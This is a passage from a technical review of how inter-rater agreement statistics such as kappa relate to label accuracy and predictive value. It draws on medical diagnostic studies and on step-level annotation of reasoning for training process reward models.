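The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but hard steps tend to confuse everyone. Suppose half the steps are so easy that every rater gets them right, and half so hard that every rater guesses. Each rater is then 75% accurate. Two raters agree on all the easy steps and half the hard ones, which gives a kappa of 0.50. From that kappa, the formula wrongly implies an accuracy of 85%. Taking the majority of three raters still gives only 75% accuracy, because on the hard steps a majority of three guesses is right no more often than a single guess.

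Correcting the loss for label errors also becomes less reliable when those errors depend on the case. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested methods that estimate how often each category is mislabeled as each of the others. These methods performed much worse when the chance of a wrong label varied from image to image than when it was uniform. Even with uniform noise, their estimates deteriorated once more than half the labels were wrong.

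Raters may also differ in skill. If mistakes in both directions are still equally likely and the labels are balanced, kappa equals (2q_A − 1)(2q_B − 1), where q_A and q_B are the raters' accuracies. A kappa of 0.40 could come from two raters who are each right 82% of the time, or from one at 95% and another at 72%. In the second case, it matters a great deal whose labels go into training. Because kappa is a product, two raters who are each right only 18% of the time would have the same kappa as two at 82%. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, though it is implausible for trained experts on most features.

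Most methods of correcting for label noise need the error rates as an input, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck to using them. In practice, Natarajan and colleagues avoid it by trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The rates could also be calculated from kappa, but any error in the assumptions above will also affect the correction.

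Kappa is weak evidence of accuracy when the ratings have been selected for agreement. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected scores from 0 to 4 for chatbot responses and measured agreement with a weighted kappa. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Part of the increase probably reflects better labels, because they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators. But they also gathered up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because those ratings still differed too much. With yes-or-no labels, keeping the three most similar ratings out of five would guarantee perfect agreement even if the raters tossed coins, since at least three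 of any five votes are the same.

### When one label is rare

Kappa also depends on how common the feature is. Let p be the share of cases that are truly positive and m the share that raters mark as positive, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Then

κ = (2q − 1)² × p(1 − p) / [m(1 − m)]

For raters who are 95% accurate, kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are positive. When 95% are positive, the same raters still agree on 90.5% of cases, but kappa falls to 0.45. Applying the formula for balanced labels to that kappa would put their accuracy at only 83%.

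Researchers call this the kappa paradox. It reflects a real problem, although they often treat it as a defect of the statistic. Among 1,000 such cases, 50 are truly negative, and a rater correctly marks about 47 of them. The rater also wrongly marks about 47 of the 950 positive cases as negative. So half of all "negative" labels are wrong, even though 95% of all labels are right. The low kappa correctly signals a problem if the labels are used to find rare faulty steps. If every label matters equally, kappa understates their value, because the discount for random flips is still (2q − 1)², or 0.81. The rule that n labels are worth κn applies only to balanced labels.

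AC1 avoids the drop. For the same raters, it rises from 0.81 with balanced cases to 0.89 when 95% are positive. But on a very common feature, AC1 can be high even when the labels carry no information. Two raters who never look at the cases and say "positive" at random 95% of the time also agree on 90.5% of cases. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.90, slightly higher than that of the raters who are 95% accurate. The two statistics can also differ widely in practice. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, Mahmood, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.33 and an AC1 of 0.94 for dark-staining cell nuclei, which a majority of assessors saw in 97% of 102 oral biopsies.

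The same effect appears in labels for language models. In *HelpSteer2*, the weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.428 even after filtering. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so raters had few real differences to agree on.

When raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues judged whether solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning, they agreed 87% of the time, but their kappa was 0.34. If the raters were equally accurate and their mistakes were random and equally likely in both directions, these figures imply that each was about 93% accurate and that about 5% of the solutions were truly flawed. Around 60% of a single rater's "flawed" labels would then be mistakes, so a training process that penalised every solution with such a label would penalise sound reasoning more often than flawed reasoning.

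### Slips, ambiguity and different thresholds

Even with balanced labels and equally skilled raters, the same kappa can have very different causes. The table below gives the percentage of cases in each combination of labels for three situations.

| Cause of disagreement | Both "present" | Only A | Only B | Both "absent" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips: each rater is 82% accurate | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.40 |
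| Ambiguity: 40% of cases are clear, and raters guess on the rest | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.40 |
| Different thresholds: A marks everything B marks, and more | 33 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0.40 |

If raters disagree because of random slips, every case has a right label, and more ratings will bring the majority closer to it. If they disagree because some cases are ambiguous, those cases have no settled answer. More ratings then give a better estimate of how opinion divides, which may be worth learning. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* therefore tests different training strategies to see whether disagreement about unstated premises is a useful signal. If raters use different thresholds, more ratings only show which threshold is most common, and whether a model learns to mark the middle third of cases depends on whose labels it gets.

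Random errors are also much easier for a learner to tolerate than patterned ones. Angluin and Laird showed that learning remains possible with any rate of independent label flips below 50%, given enough data. They also cite a proof by Kearns and Li that when an adversary places errors where they do the most harm, learning can fail as soon as the share of bad examples reaches the learner's target error rate. Labels from experts with different thresholds will rarely be that damaging, because the experts aren't trying to cause harm. But their disagreements cluster on the same borderline cases, and collecting more labels does not remove the pattern.

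Comparing how often each rater marks a feature is the easiest way to look for different thresholds. In the table, A marks 67% of cases and B marks 33% when their thresholds differ, while the rates are equal in the other two situations. Real differences can be larger. The three assessors in the study by Mahmood and colleagues recorded dividing cells above the lowest layer of the tissue in 23%, 21% and 91% of cases. Neither kappa nor alpha isolates this difference in rates. Unequal rates lower the chance agreement in Cohen's formula and so raise kappa, which *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* describes as a second kappa paradox. With different thresholds, Cohen's kappa in the table is 0.40, while Fleiss' kappa, which pools the rates, is 0.33. A clear gap between the two kappas is a sign that the raters are using the label differently. Equal rates are weaker evidence that they are using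 it in the same way, because two people can each mark half the cases for different reasons.

Having raters label the same cases twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers, shows how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, three readers interpreted scans of hip and knee prostheses twice, so each reader's results could be compared with their own earlier ones and with the other readers'. If disagreement comes from random slips, raters contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict a colleague's, which is on 30% of cases in the example above. Raters with stable but different thresholds repeat their own labels and disagree only with each other.

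Repeat ratings do not reliably separate slips from ambiguity, because a rater who guesses on unclear cases will also be inconsistent. More raters per case can help, because ambiguity concentrates disagreement on some cases, while random slips spread it evenly over all of them. With five raters, votes would split three to two on 22.5% of cases in the example with random slips and on 37.5% in the example with ambiguity. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people make more slips on difficult cases.

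None of these checks reveals a mistake that all the raters share. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for educational AI, gives the example of defining student engagement as raising a hand. Observers could agree almost perfectly on who raised a hand, and a model trained on their labels would still miss students who were engaged but quiet. A wrong reference solution can cause the same problem.

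Finding a mistake that both raters make requires evidence they did not produce, which outcome labels can sometimes provide. Outcome labels can also help to choose between the raters' thresholds. Suppose that 60% of the lesions both dermatologists mark are melanomas, compared with 20% of the lesions neither marks. If the rate among lesions that only A marks is also about 20%, A's lower threshold adds nothing to the diagnosis, but if it is close to 60%, B is overlooking a useful sign. A weak association with the outcome does not prove that the labels are wrong, because raters may correctly record a feature that has little to do with the disease.

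## How far clinicians agree on diagnostic features, and whether disputed features still predict disease

Doctors may often dispute a feature that still separates cancers from harmless lesions, or agree on one that has nothing to do with the disease. Medical researchers can test both how far clinicians agree on a feature and whether it predicts disease. They have several clinicians record the same features independently, then compare each feature with a biopsy, a later scan or what happened to the patient.

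### Dermoscopic features and melanoma

In Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues' study of 200 lesions, 17 of the 22 kappas lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The five dermatologists agreed fairly well on whether a lesion's structure was asymmetric at all (0.49), but less well on whether it was asymmetric along one axis or two (0.36). For blue-white veil, a hazy bluish area that dermatologists regard as a sign of melanoma, kappa was 0.35. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues recommend that simple checklists for non-experts include only features that most dermatologists identify easily. Their criterion is agreement alone, and the study does not report which features predicted the tissue diagnosis.

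Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, measured both how far raters agreed on features and how well those features predicted melanoma. They used 119 melanomas, all confirmed by biopsy, and 358 moles that either had a biopsy or had stayed unchanged over time. The 130 participants, nearly all regular users of dermoscopy, each recorded features for a subset of these lesions, and a typical lesion had 12 raters. The study reports agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which has the same end points as kappa. It reports prediction as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a rater records the feature in a melanoma divided by the odds for a mole. A ratio of 1 means the feature does not distinguish the two.

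| Feature | Agreement (ICC) | Odds ratio for melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Marked architectural disorder (a chaotic overall structure) | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Pattern asymmetric along both axes | 0.37 | 4.9 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.34 | 2.3 |
| Polymorphous vessels (blood vessels of several shapes) | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| Shiny white structures | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| Irregular blue globules | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| Structureless areas | 0.08 | 1.5 |
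| Pale centre with a net-like rim | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| Dark brown colour | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Judgements of a lesion's overall organisation scored well on both agreement and prediction, although their odds ratios look stronger because they compare the most extreme rating with the mildest. For the other features in the table, agreement is a poor guide to prediction. Participants agreed on dark brown colour almost as well as on architectural disorder, but they recorded it in 82% of mole ratings and 79% of melanoma ratings, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. They agreed poorly on polymorphous vessels, yet recorded them almost three times as often in melanomas as in moles.

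Structureless areas did badly on both measures. This fits the kappa of 0.05 that Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found for structureless brown areas. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* (Hunziker, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reports brown structureless areas in 70% of 40 very small melanomas, but the study had no moles for comparison. In the data from Carrera and colleagues, participants recorded structureless areas in 57% of melanoma ratings and 48% of mole ratings.

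A feature can also have a high odds ratio but rarely be useful. Polymorphous vessels, for example, were absent from 92% of melanoma ratings. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a better measure of overall usefulness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of the share of diseased cases that have the feature and the share of healthy cases that lack it. By that calculation, polymorphous vessels reach only 0.53 and marked architectural disorder 0.63. Six published checklists that combine several features scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on the same lesions, which included few easy cases.

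These associations may be inflated, because experts often form an overall impression of a lesion first and then look for features that fit it. This would explain an older result from the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, in which 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions over the internet. Their agreement was fair to good for every diagnostic method but poor for most individual features. To avoid this bias, Carrera and colleagues did not ask participants for a diagnosis, but they acknowledge that a private diagnosis may still have influenced the answers. If it did, a feature label partly reflects the rater's guess about the diagnosis, and it will add less than its odds ratio suggests to a model that already learns from biopsy results.

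Dermatologists can also reach the same correct diagnosis while describing a lesion differently. Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, had four dermatologists assess 204 images for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. They agreed closely on the diagnosis (kappa 0.91). Biopsies confirmed 88 of 91 lesions that all four had called carcinoma, though this does not show how many carcinomas they missed. When they recorded seven features, any two dermatologists gave identical descriptions for only 128 of the images on average, and one of the four caused much of the disagreement. Silva-Clavería and colleagues suggest that dermatologists look for one clear sign of the cancer and may then overlook subtler signs they don't need for the diagnosis.

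Clinicians sometimes agree more on a feature than on the diagnosis. In *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound*, six examiners agreed more on the boundary of a salivary gland tumour (0.62) than on whether the tumour was malignant (0.48).

### The same feature with other raters and images

Kappas for the same dermoscopic feature vary widely between studies. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2023), Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked 25 experts to submit good example images of particular features. Kappas on these images were 0.76 for blue-white veil, 0.78 for irregular globules and 0.89 for shiny white streaks, compared with 0.35, 0.38 and 0.55 in the study by Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues. Experts evidently agree on what a blue-white veil looks like in a textbook case but differ on how much of it an ordinary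 lesion must show to count as having one.

Spadafora, Baschieri and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopic‐Pathologic Correlates of Invasiveness and Nevus Visibility in Nevus‐Associated Melanoma*, found high agreement on ordinary clinical images too. Two dermatologists assessed 340 melanomas that had developed together with a mole, with kappas from 0.78 to 1.00. Blue-white veil and shiny white structures, which larger panels dispute, were associated with invasive rather than superficial melanoma, with odds ratios of 8.3 and 5.0 after adjustment for other features. The study used a single centre and only two main readers, so agreement may not be as high at other hospitals.

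The outcome in that study is less certain than it appears, because one pathologist reviewed the tissue. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* reports that expert pathologists had a kappa of 0.73 for invasive melanoma but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. Individual pathologists diagnosed between 4.7% and 18.6% of slides as non-invasive melanoma. Distinguishing invasive from non-invasive melanoma is therefore also a disputed judgement.

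### Mouth lesions that may become cancer

Following patients to see who develops cancer gives a firmer outcome. Oral epithelial dysplasia is abnormal growth in the lining of the mouth that sometimes turns into cancer. Mahmood and colleagues (2025) collected 102 cases with at least three years of follow-up from three British centres and one in Brazil. They estimate that 28% became cancer at the same site within five years. Three assessors recorded six features from images of the original biopsies without knowing the diagnosis or the outcome.

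| Feature | Marked by assessors 1, 2 and 3 | All three agreed | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-staining nuclei (hyperchromatism) | 95%, 96%, 95% | 91% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Nuclei of varying size and shape (nuclear pleomorphism) | 92%, 90%, 78% | 75% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Bulb-shaped downgrowths of the lining (bulbous rete pegs) | 67%, 66%, 83% | 69% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Disturbed layering (loss of stratification) | 69%, 60%, 45% | 63% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
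| Cells separating from each other (loss of cohesion) | 48%, 27%, 72% | 47% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Dividing cells above the lowest layer (suprabasal mitoses) | 23%, 21%, 91% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The assessors were unanimous on hyperchromatism in 91% of cases. Its kappa is low only because a majority marked it in 99 of the 102 lesions. This also made it useless for prediction in this sample, since its AUROC could be no higher than about 0.52 even if the other three lesions all stayed free of cancer.

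Suprabasal mitoses had the lowest agreement but still had an AUROC of 0.69. If 28 of the lesions became cancer, that would mean about 14 of them were among the 24 lesions that a majority had marked, and 14 were among the 78 unmarked lesions. Bulbous rete pegs and loss of stratification, which both had kappas of about 0.5, did about as well on their own, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70.

It would be easy to conclude that very noisy labels can predict cancer, but that is not what happened here. The published counts are enough to work out who marked what. The assessors marked 23, 21 and 93 lesions, a majority marked 24, and all three agreed on 29. Only one breakdown fits these numbers:

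| Who marked suprabasal mitoses | Lesions |
|---|---|
| All three assessors | 20 |
| Assessor 3 and one other | 4 |
| Assessor 3 alone | 69 |
| Nobody | 9 |

Assessor 3 marked every lesion that either of the others marked, plus 69 more. Assessors 1 and 2 disagreed on only four lesions, so their kappa is 0.88, but each has a kappa of about 0.05 with assessor 3. Different thresholds would produce this pattern, unlike random slips, and the scoring rule allowed them. Assessors were to mark a feature if it was "abundantly visible" and leave it unmarked if it was absent, rare or confined to one spot. Assessor 3 may have marked the feature for even one dividing cell in the wrong place. Fleiss' kappa would be 0.04 for these counts, compared with the 0.21 that Mahmood and colleagues report for a version of Cohen's kappa, and this gap also suggests different thresholds.

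The AUROC of 0.69 is for the majority label. Assessor 3 marked nearly every lesion, so a mark from either assessor 1 or assessor 2 was generally enough for a majority. The majority label therefore depended mostly on these two assessors, who almost always agreed with each other. Assessor 3 left only nine lesions unmarked, so the AUROC for that assessor's labels could not have exceeded about 0.56, even if all nine stayed free of cancer. The assessors were in effect recording two different things under one name. The overall kappa of 0.21 does not show that a model would learn a useful feature from assessor 1's labels but a nearly useless one from assessor 3's.

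Loss of cohesion shows a milder version of the same problem. The three assessors disagreed on 54 lesions. Because some marked the feature more often than others, they would have disagreed on at least 45 even if they had all ranked the lesions in the same order. Clearer instructions about the threshold for marking the feature could have prevented much of this disagreement.

### Choosing features by how well raters agree

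The six features come from an earlier study, *Prediction of malignant transformation and recurrence of oral epithelial dysplasia* (Mahmood, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022). Three pathologists recorded 12 features in 109 cases from Sheffield, 20 of which became cancer. Its hazard ratios compare the rate of cancer in lesions with and without a feature.

The three features with the highest agreement did not clearly predict cancer. They were a warty surface (kappa 0.73, hazard ratio 1.09), an abrupt change in the surface keratin (0.66 and 0.78), and a band of immune cells under the lining (0.60 and 1.80). All three hazard ratios are statistically compatible with no effect. Suprabasal mitoses and hyperchromatism had kappas of only 0.34 and 0.32, but lesions with either feature became cancer about three times as fast. Not every feature with low agreement predicted cancer, however, as crowding of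 the lowest cell layer had the lowest kappa, 0.30, and a hazard ratio of 0.88. Across the 12 features, the rank correlation between kappa and the strength of the association with cancer is about −0.2, which is not evidence of a relationship in either direction with so few features.

Mahmood and colleagues built two scores. One gives a point for each of the six features that predicted both cancer and recurrence. The other uses only the two with the best agreement, loss of cohesion and bulbous rete pegs. In the 2022 sample, the AUROC for cancer was 0.80 for the six-point score and 0.77 for the two-point score. In the 2025 sample, it was 0.81 for the six-point score and 0.73 for the two-point score.

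Agreement in the earlier study did not hold in the later one. Kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.34 for loss of cohesion and from 0.54 to 0.49 for bulbous rete pegs. The later study drew its cases from more hospitals, and one of its three assessors was new. A designer who had kept loss of cohesion for its reliability in the earlier study would have chosen one of the least reliable features in the new sample.

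These results suggest that disputed features are worth keeping, but the comparison between the scores is weak evidence for this. The six-point score contains both features of the two-point score, so its advantage shows that the four additional features carry some information, not that disputed features are better than agreed ones. One of those four, loss of stratification, had the highest kappa of all six features in the 2025 sample and predicted well on its own, so it may account for much of the gain.

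The number of features could also explain the gain. A score from two features has only three possible values, so many lesions tie, and a sum of six features averages out more errors. If all six features were equally informative, their errors were independent, and the total score followed a bell curve in both groups, going from two features to six would raise an AUROC of 0.73 to about 0.86, more than the 0.81 that Mahmood and colleagues observed. A fairer test would compare the two most disputed features with the two least disputed ones.

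The sample is also small. The 95% intervals run from 0.72 to 0.89 for the six-point score and from 0.64 to 0.82 for the two-point score. The difference is still statistically significant (p = 0.004) because both scores were calculated for the same lesions.

Finally, these AUROCs depend on majority labels, and a pathologist usually works alone. When Mahmood and colleagues calculated the scores for each rater separately in 2022, the advantage of six features disappeared:

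| Labels from | Two-point score | Six-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Rater 2 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| Rater 3 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Majority | 0.774 | 0.799 |

This is what one would expect if the more disputed features help only after several raters' mistakes have cancelled out. The 2025 study does not confirm this explanation, because its six-point score was also better for individual assessors. It is therefore still unclear whether a single rater's labels for disputed features are worth using.

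The 2025 data also provide early evidence that the individual weights matter little. Giving each feature its own weight, chosen to fit the outcomes, raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.82. Even that small gain is probably an overestimate if the weights were chosen and tested on the same 102 cases.

### Radiologists who agree and are wrong

Chest radiology shows the opposite danger, in which agreement makes a judgement look more reliable than it is. Chung, Ciompi and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, studied nodules that look like hazy spots on CT scans of the lungs. Many are infections that clear up, while those that persist may be cancer or an early stage of it. Four radiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, described 172 nodules, using a single scan of each, and estimated whether each would persist.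 A follow-up scan showed whether the nodule was still there, but not whether it was cancer.

Average agreement between pairs of radiologists was 89% on whether the nodule pulled on the lung's outer lining, 81% on whether it had a solid part, and 64% on whether its margin was well defined. These percentages include agreement by chance. The radiologists recorded pulling on the lining in only about 9% of their assessments, so they would have agreed on it about 84% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.3 for this feature, roughly the same as for the margin, even though the uncorrected agreement was 25 percentage points higher. For a solid part, kappa is about 0.6. All of these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed 49 nodules that at least two radiologists did not consider to be of this type.

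None of the features significantly distinguished persistent from temporary nodules for all four radiologists. A solid part and pulling on the lining each did so for two. Pulling on the lining was fairly informative when recorded, since 48 of the 60 recordings (80%) were for nodules that persisted, compared with 59% of nodules overall.

The radiologists' final judgements are more worrying, because they often made the same mistakes. All four gave the same verdict on 105 nodules and were wrong about 37 of them. Given how often each was wrong about persistent and temporary nodules, they would have been unanimously wrong about only 7 if their mistakes had been independent. At least 29 of the 37 were persistent nodules that all four expected to disappear, which is the more dangerous mistake. Averaging the four radiologists' estimates gave an AUROC of 0.75, no better than the two best radiologists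 achieved individually. More opinions do not help when everyone misreads the same appearance in the same way, and only the follow-up scan revealed these errors.

Pathologists may agree that a mouth lesion has no dysplasia because they overlook the same kind of dysplasia. Khurram, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia* that the most harmful error in practice is to miss dysplasia altogether, especially when the tissue is badly organised but the individual cells look normal. They cite a cohort of nearly 5,000 patients with white patches in the mouth, in which about 40% of the cancers arose from lesions where an earlier biopsy had found no dysplasia, though some of those biopsies may have been correct at the time.

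### Disagreement as a diagnostic sign

Cases on which experts disagree are also more likely to be malignant, at least in dermoscopy. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) compared outlines that different people had drawn around the same lesions in 2,394 images. It measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. The average was 0.79 for benign lesions and 0.75 for malignant ones, probably because malignant lesions tend to have less distinct borders. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between lesions (standard deviation about 0.22), so disagreement about a single lesion is only weak evidence that it is malignant.

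Carrera and colleagues found a stronger sign of the same kind. In 2.5% of melanoma ratings but only 0.7% of mole ratings, raters said they could not judge whether the lesion's outline was symmetric. Developers who keep only the cases on which raters agree, or who discard "cannot tell" answers, will therefore tend to remove malignant lesions from the training data.

### Why both quantities need measuring

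Khurram and colleagues describe reproducibility and predictive value as independent, and warn that improving agreement on a grade does not necessarily make it a better predictor. The two are separate but not independent, because random mistakes in recording a feature make it a worse predictor. Suppose a feature is present in 60% of lesions that become cancer and 20% of those that do not, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. A rater who is right 82% of the time will record it in about 56% and 31% of the two groups, and the AUROC falls to 0.63. A majority vote of three such raters would recover about half of the loss if their mistakes are independent.

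A higher kappa does not mean that one feature predicts disease better than another, since a warty surface can be easy to recognise but irrelevant to cancer. An AUROC calculated from majority labels also does not show how well one rater's labels would predict disease. To find out whether a disputed feature is worth using, researchers need labels from several raters on the same cases, outcomes that do not depend on those raters, and separate results for each rater and for the majority.

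## How far annotators agree on reasoning steps in mathematics, code and clinical text

Annotators agree well when judging steps in written solutions to easy problems, but they agree less on hard problems and on flaws that don't change the final answer. Measured agreement also depends on labelling rules that have little to do with expertise, such as how to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

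### Finding the first error in mathematics

For the ProcessBench test set, Zheng and colleagues asked mathematicians to name the earliest step that contains an error, or to say there is none. Three experts judged each solution. If their answers differed, a fourth expert joined, then a fifth if needed, until three answers matched. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

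| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

If the dropped solutions are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of everything they judged.

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task. Flawed olympiad-level solutions have about nine steps on average, and experts who all see that a solution is wrong but point to different steps count as disagreeing. The left column therefore understates how often they agree that a solution is wrong. With so many possible answers, three matching answers out of five are also much stronger evidence of real agreement than they would be for a yes-or-no label, where at least three of five always match. Five people guessing at random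 among nine steps and "no error" would give at least three matching answers only about 9% of the time.

The experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Agreement would probably have been lower without the solutions.

Finally, the researchers removed the few solutions (under 1%) in which the experts found no error despite a wrong final answer. This is a good use of outcome labels to check step labels, because correct steps cannot lead to an answer marked wrong unless the reference answer is wrong.

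### Flaws behind right answers

The error rates that Uesato and colleagues report for reasoning behind right answers are averages over two raters. They also give the rates if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters object, and if one objection is enough. The table gives these figures for four of the models compared earlier.

| Starting point and training signal | Average | Both raters object | At least one objects |
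|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, final answers | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Five examples, answer-trained scorer | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Human-written solutions, answer-trained scorer | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Human-written solutions, PRM | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

The raters read about 200 solutions per model. For the model trained against a PRM, at least one rater objected to about 14 solutions, but both objected to only one. For the model with the lowest average, they never objected to the same solution. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.1 for the PRM-trained model and slightly below zero for the other. Both values are imprecise because objections were rare, but they give no reason to trust a single rater's objection to a solution from a good model.

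Some comparisons between models depend on whether one rater's objection is enough or both must object. The model trained on final answers from five examples did worse than the PRM-trained model under either count. But replacing the raw answer reward with an answer-trained scorer appears to help only when objections from a single rater count. When both raters must object, the replacement raises the objection rate slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%.

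Uesato and colleagues screened their annotators, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. However, the researchers built the test from solutions on which three of them had agreed unanimously. Such a test removes people who miss clear mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how the rest will judge subtle ones.

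### Screening labellers and reviewing their work

For PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels, Lightman and colleagues checked labellers' judgements against their own. For nearly all of the data collection, candidates first had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work. They used the results to remove labellers whose quality slipped and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

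This procedure reduces careless errors and brings labellers closer to one standard. If they agree afterwards, they have learned the researchers' standard, but other mathematicians might still apply a different one. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) relied on repeated review instead. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. One person labelled each step, and three rounds of review followed. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. The solutions contained 1,860 steps in total, so each label took about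 16 minutes of work on average.

Under the strict instructions, a step counts as incorrect if it rests in any way on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is sound. Annotators must also check that the conditions of any cited theorem hold, and that a second case really does follow when a solution says it "follows similarly". Rules like these settle many disputes in advance. However, reviewers who see the first annotator's labels do not give independent opinions, so their agreement cannot be converted into an error rate.

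### Clinical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* gives the most detailed figures for medicine. It started from sound reasoning about published cases and exam questions, then used language models to insert 14 kinds of error, such as removing a safety check, changing a number or inventing a test result. Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 altered solutions. Usually one physician annotated a solution and another checked the result, but for 1,000 solutions two physicians worked independently. Across 5,763 steps, they agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a step was wrong, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.71).

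The two figures together imply that the labels were close to evenly split, so the formula for balanced labels applies and gives an accuracy of about 92% for a single physician. This estimate is probably too high, because the system that had inserted the errors also proposed the labels that both physicians started from. When both accepted a proposed label without much thought, they agreed automatically. If they had done this for half of the steps, they would have agreed on only 69% of the other half, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

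The errors are also artificial. A model inserted each one by making a definite change to a sound text, which leaves less room for dispute than a doubtful inference that arises naturally. Some inserted errors are recognisable from their wording alone. A simple word-frequency classifier, given only a single step, reached an AUROC of 0.75 at telling wrong steps from correct ones of similar length and position. When the researchers replaced each question with an unrelated one, a PRM trained on the data classified about 97% of steps the same way, although reasoning that is correct for one patient should often look wrong for another. High agreement on these steps may therefore not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

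Even so, physician review made the labels more useful. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter PRM with and without the physicians' corrections, three times each:

| Measure | With physician review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps detected | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Correct steps accepted in altered solutions | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Unaltered solutions with at least one false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |

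Training on physician-reviewed labels raised the detection of wrong steps by 6.55 percentage points (standard deviation 2.45 across runs). It also cut false alarms on sound solutions by more than half, but led to a few more rejections of correct steps in altered solutions. Physicians had reviewed the test labels too, so part of the gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions. Unlike agreement figures alone, this experiment measures what expert review adds to training.

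Agreement was much lower when physicians judged how far new evidence should change a diagnosis. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 194 real emergency-room cases. Two emergency physicians independently rated how each new test result or finding affected the likelihood of each possible diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). They gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the disagreements, so nearly half of the reference scores depended on that person's view.

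With five options instead of two, these physicians had more ways to disagree. If they used all five scores equally often, they would match by chance 20% of the time and kappa would be 0.41. Kappa would be lower if they both favoured the same scores. But exact agreement counts a disagreement between +1 and +2 the same as one between −2 and +2. The physicians' rankings of the possible diagnoses at the end of a case had a correlation of 0.77, so they largely agreed on which were more likely. A trainer could reasonably give more weight to the direction of such a label than to its exact size.

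Mehandru and colleagues note that an earlier study of emergency-room diagnoses found similar agreement, with 54% exact matches and a kappa of 0.51. Physicians in that study scored lists of possible diagnoses, which Mehandru and colleagues consider an easier task.

### Code and software agents

Running code is an unusually good way to check an outcome, but the reasoning steps still need a judge. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that reveal bugs. A model analyses the bug, designs an input that should trigger it, and predicts the correct output. Running the program shows whether the finished test works, but not whether the analysis was sound.

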